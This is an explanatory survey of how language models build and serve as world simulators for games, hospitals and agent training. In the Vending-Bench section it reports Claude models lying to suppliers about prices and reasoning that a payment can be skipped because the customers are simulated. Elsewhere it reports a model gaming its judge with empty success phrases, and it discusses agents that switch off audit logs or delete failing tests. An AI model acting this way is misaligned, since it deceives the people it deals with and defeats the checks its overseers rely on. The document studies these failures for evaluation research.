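Both programs reproduce the data perfectly and agree on nine of the ten cells. A computer would run either one for a million steps without error. But after the tenth press from cell 0, the piece is against a wall in one rollout and back at the start in the other.

Pressing "right" at cell 9 would distinguish the two programs. More presses in cells 0 to 8 wouldn't help, because both programs make the same prediction there. If the piece stays at cell 9, that is a *counterexample* to the wrap-around program, and the model has to drop or repair it. Other programs would still fit everything seen so far, such as one in which the wall gives way on the fourth bump. To rule that one out, the agent needs written rules, background knowledge, a preference for simple programs, or more bumps.

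Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, give a real case from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. In one game a bar of 64 lit cells shrinks as the player uses up a hidden budget of $M$ moves. After $n$ moves, the number of lit cells is

$$p_n = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{64\,(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

When 63 cells remain after the first move, the budget $M$ could be anything from 43 to 127. When 61 remain after the second, the range narrows to 43 to 51. The true budget was 50. Nine simulators that differ only in their value of $M$ still fit both observations, and each has the player losing at a different point.

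### Searching for the right rules

Systems that write simulators usually work in a loop:

1. A language model writes a program from whatever rules and recorded transitions it has.
2. A computer replays the recorded transitions through the program and compares the results.
3. The language model receives the mismatches and crashes as error reports and revises the program.
4. The loop ends when every transition matches or the budget runs out.

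A repair can make a program worse, so the system also has to decide which version to work on next. WorldCoder, published in 2024 by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, arranges candidate programs in a tree and uses a randomised rule to choose which one the language model should improve. The same year, Nicola Dainese and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to guide the writing of such programs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) built on both and extended the approach to two-player games, including games with hidden cards.

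Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the written rules of ten games and five recorded playthroughs of each, with moves chosen at random. Four of the games were new, so the model couldn't have seen their code. For the five games without hidden information, it wrote a correct simulator every time. These included backgammon, where the program treats each dice roll as a move by an extra "chance" player with fixed odds and everything else is deterministic.

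In all five games, a search program using these simulators beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. It also played competitively against the same search program running on the real game code.

Games with hidden information were harder because the program has to guess what the player can't see, such as the opponent's cards, as well as apply the rules. Lehrach and colleagues tested each guess by running it forward and checking that it reproduced what the player had seen. The table shows results on new games for simulators written using recordings that revealed the hidden cards.

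| Game | Transitions predicted correctly | Guesses that fit what the player saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% |
| Leduc poker (a very small form of poker) | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 99% |
| Hand of war (new) | 98% | 94% |
| Gin rummy | 75–79% | 54% |

The language model failed to write a correct simulator for gin rummy, even after 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause is the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. The transition score for gin rummy is given as a range because the paper's text and table differ slightly.

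When the recordings didn't reveal the hidden cards, the guesses got worse. For the bargaining game, the program passed every test on its five recordings but only 67% on new games. Different programs can fit the same recordings, as the wall and the wrap-around both fit the recorded presses. The test can also show that a guessed hand is possible, but not that the program proposes it as often as it should. A simulator could deal the opponent an ace in every game and still pass, provided an ace was never ruled out.

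These weaknesses hurt play less than one would expect from the scores. When the cards were revealed in training, the simulator-based player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every hidden-information game except Hand of war. Its result in gin rummy was largely because Gemini played very weakly and often forfeited.

### The rule that testing misses

Random playthroughs are a poor test if good players reach positions that random players seldom do. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a board game to show this. Its tiebreak rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without the rule was 100% accurate on a test of random playthroughs and at least 98% accurate on the positions that its own search visited. Yet a player using it won 40.4% of games against one using the true rules, compared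 with 49.5% when both used the true rules.

If a random game triggers the rule with probability $r$ and the test contains $N$ independent games, the test misses the rule with probability $(1-r)^N$. Multiplying this by the cost $c$ of lacking the rule gives the expected harm:

$$\text{danger} = c\,(1-r)^N$$

With $r$ = 2.5%, the rule never comes up in five games 88% of the time, and never comes up in a hundred games 8% of the time. Lehrach and colleagues also used five games, but their model had the written rules as well. The formula covers only cases where the rule never comes up in the test. A model may also see the rule applied and fail to include it in the code.

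That happened when Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written rules and supplied examples of its effects instead. The GPT-5.4 models in the experiment never recovered the rule, however many examples they got. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules into code but don't infer them, and recommends completing the written rules rather than adding data. Choosing better test games also helps. In another purpose-built game, a faulty simulator passed 8,156 checks on 2,000 random playthroughs and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random playthroughs with a game by a strong planner exposed the fault. But the planner needed the true rules, which the builder of a simulator usually lacks.

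### Questioning a hidden machine

An agent that can choose its own experiments has an advantage over one that receives a fixed set of recordings. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s for finite automata, which Vafa and colleagues used in their tests of coherence. The best-known method, Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, uses two kinds of question, which *Learning automata and transducers* (2020) describes. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the hidden machine accepts a particular string. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the reply includes a string on which the two machines differ.

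L\* uses membership queries to work out which histories lead to different futures, then proposes the smallest machine consistent with the answers. Each counterexample reveals a distinction that the proposed machine lacks. The algorithm always finds the hidden machine, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

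In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the same two kinds of question. The agents could identify some hidden machines, but performance fell sharply as the number of states grew. Reasoning models did much better than the others. The agents still chose poor queries, failed to combine the answers they received and proposed machines that didn't follow from the evidence. They were far less reliable and efficient than the classical algorithms.

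The comparison is demanding because L\* is built only for this task and has been proven to work. But the algorithm dates from 1987, and current models were surely trained on descriptions of it. Exposure to a method for identifying a system evidently didn't ensure that the agents carried it out over a long series of questions.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a less abstract version of the same task. A player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, chooses an action and sees the next grid. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. The player can't make equivalence queries, and every experiment uses a move. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores $100(h/a)^2$ points, up to 115, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25.

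The agents in *Tycho* can write a Python simulator for each game. Its four parts set up the state, update it after an action, draw the resulting grid, and check whether the player has won or lost. The simulator carries its state forward from the start of the level because identical grids can have different futures. In a scrolling game, for instance, the same view may appear in two parts of a larger map.

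Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of using such simulators on the 25 public games, with Claude Opus 4.8. The average score was 88.5 when the playing agent decided when to ask for a simulator. It was only 83.1 when the system repaired the simulator automatically after every failed check, even though those simulators reproduced the recorded moves much more accurately. Each arrangement was run once, so some of the gap may be luck. More accurate simulators don't necessarily lead to better play, because a simulator can get every movement right without including the goal, and an agent may spend effort perfecting details that don't affect its next decision.

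The public games are now easy for newer models, even without a written simulator. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all averaged at least 98.7 without one. Simulators now mainly reduce the number of actions a model needs, as they did for the GPT-6.2 models. The Claude models didn't write one unless the system prompted them to. GPT-6.2 Sol got a perfect score for about $31 of computation, a hundredth of what Claude Opus 5 had cost less than four months earlier.

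These results seem to conflict with Aguilar Martín's conclusion that models don't infer rules from examples, since the players of ARC-AGI-3 had no written rules to translate. But they used stronger models, had more attempts and could choose their own experiments. The games also contain objects, timers and tools that resemble things in other games, while the states of an abstract automaton need not resemble anything.

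Results on the games the organisers keep back depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that it scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own interface. Memory probably explains much of the difference. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the system kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old material to make room. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter, and 72.56% for the winner of the open competition, whose entries had to run offline.

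Current systems can therefore work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from very little experience. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence that their long rollouts are accurate, because the test is closed-loop.

### Fitting a simulator to real data

Hospitals and supply chains have no game code behind them to recover. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, divide the job of simulating such systems between a language model and a fitting algorithm. They write the simulator as

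$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t;\, \lambda, \omega)$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is whatever people do to the system, $\lambda$ is the structure and $\omega$ holds the numbers. The structure says which parts exist and what affects what. For a hospital, it might link arrivals to beds and beds to discharges. The numbers say how many patients arrive per day and how long they stay.

The language model proposes the simulator's structure as code. It does this well because its training data includes a lot of text about hospitals, but it is poor at guessing exact rates. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers until simulated histories resemble the recorded ones. The algorithm treats the simulator as a black box, so the simulator can contain random events and sudden jumps. Finally, the system describes the remaining mismatches in a short written report, such as too many simulated patients in intensive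 care at weekends, and the language model uses the report to revise the structure.

Tuning a simulator's parameters to fit the data can hide a mistake in its structure. Suppose intensive care fills up every weekend. In one simulator, more patients arrive at weekends, and in another, fewer go home because fewer doctors are on duty. With suitable parameters, both can match the record of occupied beds. But if the hospital adds weekend doctors, the second simulator predicts that beds will free up, while the first predicts almost no change. Counting arrivals and discharges separately will distinguish the simulators, and so will a trial with extra doctors, but more records of occupied beds won't.

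One version of the fitting step produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. Holt and colleagues caution that this range assumes the structure is correct. A narrow range for the weekend arrival rate would not show whether arrivals are why the beds are full.

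## Correcting rollouts with observations, checks and training

A simulator can match every record of a hospital's beds and still be wrong about the effect of adding doctors. Users can get a better answer by trying the action and observing the result, having something other than the model check each predicted step, or training the model on more records of real actions and their results. Software agents rely mostly on observing the results of their actions, and they now complete very long tasks this way.

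### What a 27-hour task measures

METR rates agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour. It doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

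The 27 hours are how long the job would take a person, not a span of events that these models predict. As it works, an agent runs commands, reads error messages and tests its code, and each real output replaces what it expected to see.

Suppose a job takes $n$ commands. The agent is wrong about the result of each one with probability $e$, and it notices and repairs a share $d$ of those mistakes. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, then

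$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - e(1-d)\big)^n$$

With 1,000 commands and $e$ = 1%, the agent succeeds 0.004% of the time if it repairs none of its mistakes and 90% of the time if it repairs 99% of them. An agent would succeed about 50% of the time if it mispredicted 1% of results and repaired 93% of its mistakes, or if it mispredicted 10% and repaired 99.3%. We therefore can't infer how accurate an agent's predictions are from its time horizon. In principle, an agent could predict nothing and just undo every change that fails a test.

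*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites an argument in the other direction, a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent that generalises across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. If today's agents are general enough for the proof to apply, they have some model of their environments, but the proof doesn't establish how many steps they could reliably simulate without new observations.

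A more direct test makes the agent commit to a prediction before each result arrives. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, build this into training for a model that designs molecules. The model predicts five properties of a molecule before an outside program calculates them, and its reward for each attempt is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r^{\text{eval}} + \alpha\,\big(1 - D(\hat o, o)\big)$$

where $r^{\text{eval}}$ is the molecule's score, $D$ measures the gap between the predicted properties $\hat o$ and the real ones $o$, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts. The system found better molecules on average than six other methods with the same budget of 3,000 evaluations, although that comparison alone doesn't show how much the prediction reward contributed.

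Feedback also has to reveal the mistake. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, a task that depends on judgment, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An agent can test its code by running it, but it has no similarly quick test of whether an evaluation will be useful. The models may also just have had poor ideas, so this is weak evidence about feedback.

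### A year of running a vending machine

An agent can lose track of the state even with constant observations, because each observation shows only part of the situation. Suppose an agent orders cola on Monday for delivery on Friday. On Wednesday it checks its storage room and finds no cola. It would see the same thing if it had never placed the order, so it has to remember the order to avoid placing it twice.

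Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, consists largely of such situations. The agent runs a simulated vending machine and has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple. Petersson (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so Petersson doubts that memory limits caused them.

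The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives agents proper tools for notes and reminders. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. The table shows average year-end bank balances, rounded to the nearest $100, from results published between September and November 2026.

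| Player | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Good human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |

The human figure is an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* attributes to Andon Labs. The best model makes about a quarter of that. However, the balance measures business skill as well as state tracking. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth partly because it placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. Its memory also failed to keep up, but the balance doesn't show how much money it lost as a result.

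The agents' statements about prices are more direct evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that models "misremember prices all the time". It therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true price in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Some apparent memory errors count as lies under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, but 13 steps later it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and been refused. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged those amounts. It had to track the real prices correctly to calculate the false ones.

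The rule can also make the opposite mistake. A model may have the true price in its context and retrieve an older one by mistake, the same problem models have with overwritten variables. The evidence shows that agents in late 2026 still lose track of facts they have observed, but "all the time" is not a measured error rate. The strongest agents at least show no general decline over the year. Andon Labs reports that they keep using their tools at a steady rate until the end.

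### Seventeen million checked lines

A checker can catch a mistake before anything else depends on it. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

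Without a checker, nobody could trust a chain of 17 million lines. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 24 million. Lean removes this problem by keeping the state itself, which consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. When a model writes a step, Lean applies it by fixed rules and either computes the new state or rejects the step.

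In simulator terms, Lean supplies the transition rule and the model chooses the actions. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can find the right actions, but it doesn't show that Claude could predict millions of successive states unaided. A finished proof also omits the steps that Lean rejected. The number of lines doesn't show how much reasoning the result needed, since a version posted five days later has only 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions.

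Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are much shorter than the proof. Planning verifiers have the same limitation.

Most of the situations people ask chatbots about have no such checker. Software is an intermediate case, because running a program shows only what it does with the inputs somebody tries. For a supplier's reply, a patient's recovery or a voter's reaction, nobody can specify which next states are possible. A simulated supplier can agree to a discount or refuse it without breaking any rule. A program could still reject contradictions, such as a machine selling the same can twice, but it would accept any consistent story. Records of past events are the best guide to what happens next in these situations.

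### Ten million recorded trajectories

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains language models on such records. It uses more than 10 million trajectories, each a series of actions and the observations that followed, from seven kinds of environment: software tools, search engines, terminals, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The screens appear as text descriptions. Given a description $c$ of the environment and the history so far, the model predicts the next observation:

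$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Training has three stages.

1. The model learns to predict real observations directly, without reasoning first. It also reads texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge. Turns in which a tool merely repeats its input count for very little, and turns that return new information, such as the contents of a file, count in full.
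2. The model learns to reason before predicting. A general reasoning model makes three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, and a judge picks the best. The 7,094 examples whose best attempt is good enough become training data.
3. Reinforcement learning then improves the predictions, using a pool of about 92,000 trajectories. A language model compares each prediction with the real observation and scores its format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checks whether the prediction is right. The judge's scores count for nine times as much as the program's.

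The developers also tried asking a judge only whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely improved with this reward, mainly because the judge often rejected predictions that were nearly or exactly right.

The model also learned to raise its score from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted observations, which didn't make the predictions more accurate. The developers responded by requiring exact matches wherever the correct output is fixed and by anchoring the score to the program's checks. A simulator that did this would be dangerous to train agents with, because it would report success whether or not their actions had worked.

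The developers tested their models on AgentWorldBench, which they built from the runs of five frontier models on nine established benchmarks, using data sources separate from those used in training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that its models significantly outperform existing frontier models on this test. The model sees the true history before each prediction, so the test measures only single steps. A language model rates the predictions and can give partial credit to an answer that EnvSimBench would mark wrong. Partial credit is fairer when the real output contains an unpredictable clock time, but it makes it harder to say how often the predicted facts were right. Factuality improved the most during reinforcement learning, by a relative 11.3%, but remained the lowest of the five scores.

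For phones, websites and desktops, the developers removed training turns in which nothing effectively changed, because most of these came from slow systems and would teach the model to copy the old screen. But some clicks, such as those on a disabled button, really do nothing, and a model trained on few such examples may wrongly predict a change.

### Better agents from imperfect simulators

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained in simulated environments gained more than agents trained only in real ones. It also reports that a model did better as an agent on seven benchmarks after first learning to predict environments. *WebWorld* trained a website simulator on over a million real browsing sessions. Qwen3-14B improved by 9.2% on the WebArena benchmark after training on trajectories from this simulator, which brought the small model roughly level with GPT-4o.

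*Qwen-AgentWorld* explains that a simulator can train an agent better than the real environment because developers can control what happens in it. They can tell the simulator to return only part of a search result, so that the agent has to look further. One example prompt specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large installation must download fully and then fail while unpacking. Such cases are rare in real records, and an agent that practises on them learns to handle them. Gains in training show that this practice was useful, but it can be useful without the simulator accurately representing any particular system.

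In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use real environments to teach an agent to simulate futures in its reasoning. They first have a model try several sequences of actions from the same situation and record what happens. A language model then writes a text that summarises these branches, compares them and chooses an action. The agent is trained to write such texts itself. These training examples describe futures that actually occurred, whereas examples that a reasoning model writes without trying the actions can pass on that model's mistakes.

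In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the agent writes its reasoning and a plan, and the system carries out the plan in the environment. The agent then sees the states that actually result and rewrites its reasoning. Training on the corrected text gives the agent far more information than a single reward at the end of the task would.

Yu and colleagues tested Dyna-Mind on Sokoban, the household game ALFWorld and tasks on Android phones, and report that both stages help. The method still rewards accurate simulation only indirectly. A rewritten answer earns its extra reward when it solves the task and beats the average attempt, so wrong predictions that do no harm can persist. The system must also be able to return the environment to an earlier state after trying a plan, which rules out most real purchases and deletions.

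### Predicting several steps in one call

Recorded transitions can also teach a model to predict further than one step. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, compare three ways to predict the state after $k$ actions, starting from a written description $Z_t$:

$$\text{Recursive:}\quad Z_{t+j} = f(Z_{t+j-1},\, a_{t+j-1}) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \ldots, k$$

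$$\text{Direct:}\quad Z_{t+k} = f(Z_t,\, a_t, \ldots, a_{t+k-1})$$

$$\text{Structured:}\quad \Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_k = f(Z_t,\, a_t, \ldots, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad Z_{t+i} = \mathrm{Apply}(Z_t,\, \Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_i)$$

The recursive method is an ordinary rollout that calls the model once for each step. The direct method predicts the final state without predicting the states in between. The structured method reads all the actions at once and writes a short list of changes for each, which an ordinary program then applies. Here is how the structured method would handle three actions on a computer with two files.

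| Action | Change the model writes | State the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | `report.txt`, `notes.txt` |
| Delete `report.txt` | Remove `report.txt` | `notes.txt` |
| Create the folder `old` | Add `old/` | `notes.txt`, `old/` |
| Move `notes.txt` into `old` | Replace `notes.txt` with `old/notes.txt` | `old/`, `old/notes.txt` |

The model never has to copy out `notes.txt` while it deals with the other file, so it can't accidentally drop it.

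The recordings contain actions and observations but no correct descriptions of the state, so the researchers can't train the model on the right list of changes. They begin with lists written by a teacher model and keep those that lead to good predictions of the final observation. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$\text{reward} = \text{fmt}\cdot(\alpha_1\, q_{\text{end}} + \alpha_2\, q_{\text{gain}} + \alpha_3\, q_{\text{mid}})$$

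where fmt is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 if it doesn't, $q_{\text{end}}$ is the quality of the final prediction, and $q_{\text{mid}}$ is the average quality along the way. The middle term, $q_{\text{gain}}$, rewards the written state only if it leads to a better prediction than the raw history does.

At ten steps, the structured method beat the strongest methods working directly from the raw history by a relative 12.3% on a set of simulated science tasks and 9.3% on CEO-Bench. On a collection of text adventures, its error was nearly 30% lower. Only its predictions showed a statistically significant response to changes in the planned actions. The other methods' predictions showed no such response or changed in the wrong direction, a serious fault in a simulator meant for comparing plans.

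When the researchers planted a false fact in the starting state, it persisted through the recursive rollout, but its effect faded under the structured method. Errors can still spread under the structured method because the model writes its changes one after another and each can depend on the earlier ones, so a mistake about the first action can affect the prediction for the second. The method also requires all the actions in advance. This suits a planner comparing fixed sequences, but an agent that chooses each action after seeing the last result needs a simulator that predicts the effect of one action at a time.

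### Remembering a deleted file

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, built such a simulator, called Trace2Env. Their main example is an agent that deletes `report.txt`. A terminal usually prints nothing after a deletion, so no observation shows that the file is gone. If the agent tries to read the file twenty turns later, the simulator must return an error. A model that only continues the conversation has to infer again from the old command that the file was deleted.

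Trace2Env stores the consequence when it happens. From recordings of the real system, a language model first compiles a "worldbook" of possible actions, examples and general rules. During a simulation, each turn has four steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's action, the current state and the relevant parts of the worldbook.
2. It proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state.
3. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state and checks them against the worldbook's rules and constraints.
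4. If they pass, the program saves the new state and sends the reply.

The simulator keeps general knowledge separate from facts about the current case. A recording may show how a terminal displays a file, but it isn't evidence that the file exists in this simulation. If the state doesn't mention a file, the simulator treats its existence as unknown.

Trace2Env needs no extra training of the language model. Long and colleagues report that it predicts single steps better than ordinary prompting on all five AgentWorldBench measures. They also had agents play two text games inside the simulator and then replayed the agents' actions in the real games, much as *From Word to World* did. More actions remained valid than when the agents had played in an ordinary prompted simulator.

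Step 3 resembles Lean's check, but it is much weaker. The rules come from the recordings, so, like the wrap-around program, they can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong about the next case. The program can reject a change that breaks a rule, but it may not catch the model's failure to propose a change, such as the deletion.

### When a language model is the environment

Developers most want simulators when the real system is hard to use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives irreversible operations, private company systems and software with no public version as examples. It describes simulating about 4,000 environments to train agents. In this kind of training, the simulator's state determines what the agent sees and often whether it has succeeded. These invented cases show several ways an error in that state can mislead the developer.

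| What the agent does | What would really be true | What the simulator's state contains | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug | The test is missing and the bug remains | The test is present and passes | Training rewards the deletion |
| Switches off the audit log, then copies customer data | The log has no record of the copying | The log is running and complete | A safety test misses the cover-up |
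| Backs up a database, then deletes the original | The data are safe in the backup | There is no backup | A safety test reports destroyed data |

The agent's screen may look normal in all three cases. This is the silent corruption that was common in EnvSimBench's larger updates.

False successes can also be common. They made up nearly a third of GPT-4o-mini's successes in the simulated TextWorld. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so an agent trained there could come to depend on the simulator's mistakes.

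Serious misbehaviour may also be rare in safety tests, so most alarms could be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test runs contain real harm and a state error reverses the verdict in 5% of runs, whatever the agent did. The test would raise about 59 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be real. The 5% is only an illustration, because there don't seem to be published measurements of how often simulator errors reverse the verdict of a safety test.

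Training an agent in a simulator is easier to defend than testing its safety in one. A developer can train the agent on simulated websites and then measure it on real ones. *WebWorld*, for example, reports a 9.2% gain on a separate benchmark. If the agent learned mostly bad habits from the simulator, its final score would fall, though a rare bad habit might not show up in an average. Developers often have no later measurement to correct a simulated safety test, because they use the test to decide whether the agent should reach the real system at all.

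Even a simulator that never makes a state error may not show how an agent would behave in reality, because the agent may recognise the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including how the benchmark simulates demand for each product, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. *新智元* notes that some of these suspicions were right. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It still refused to commit insurance fraud, so it didn't treat the simulation as permission to do anything. One benchmark can't establish what either model would do with real customers, but a simulator that contradicts itself gives an agent another reason to think that its actions have no real consequences.

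If a real copy of the system exists, a tester can use the simulator to find suspicious runs, then repeat the agent's actions in the copy to check whether the log was really off or the backup existed. But if the agent's choices depended on a false reply from the simulator, the tester has to let the agent choose again from that point.

Testers may not have a copy of a private or irreversible system to use. They can still keep the state in ordinary code, record every change the language model proposes, and have a person read the record behind each alarm. Hidden harm raises no alarm, so someone would also have to read a sample of the records from runs without alarms.
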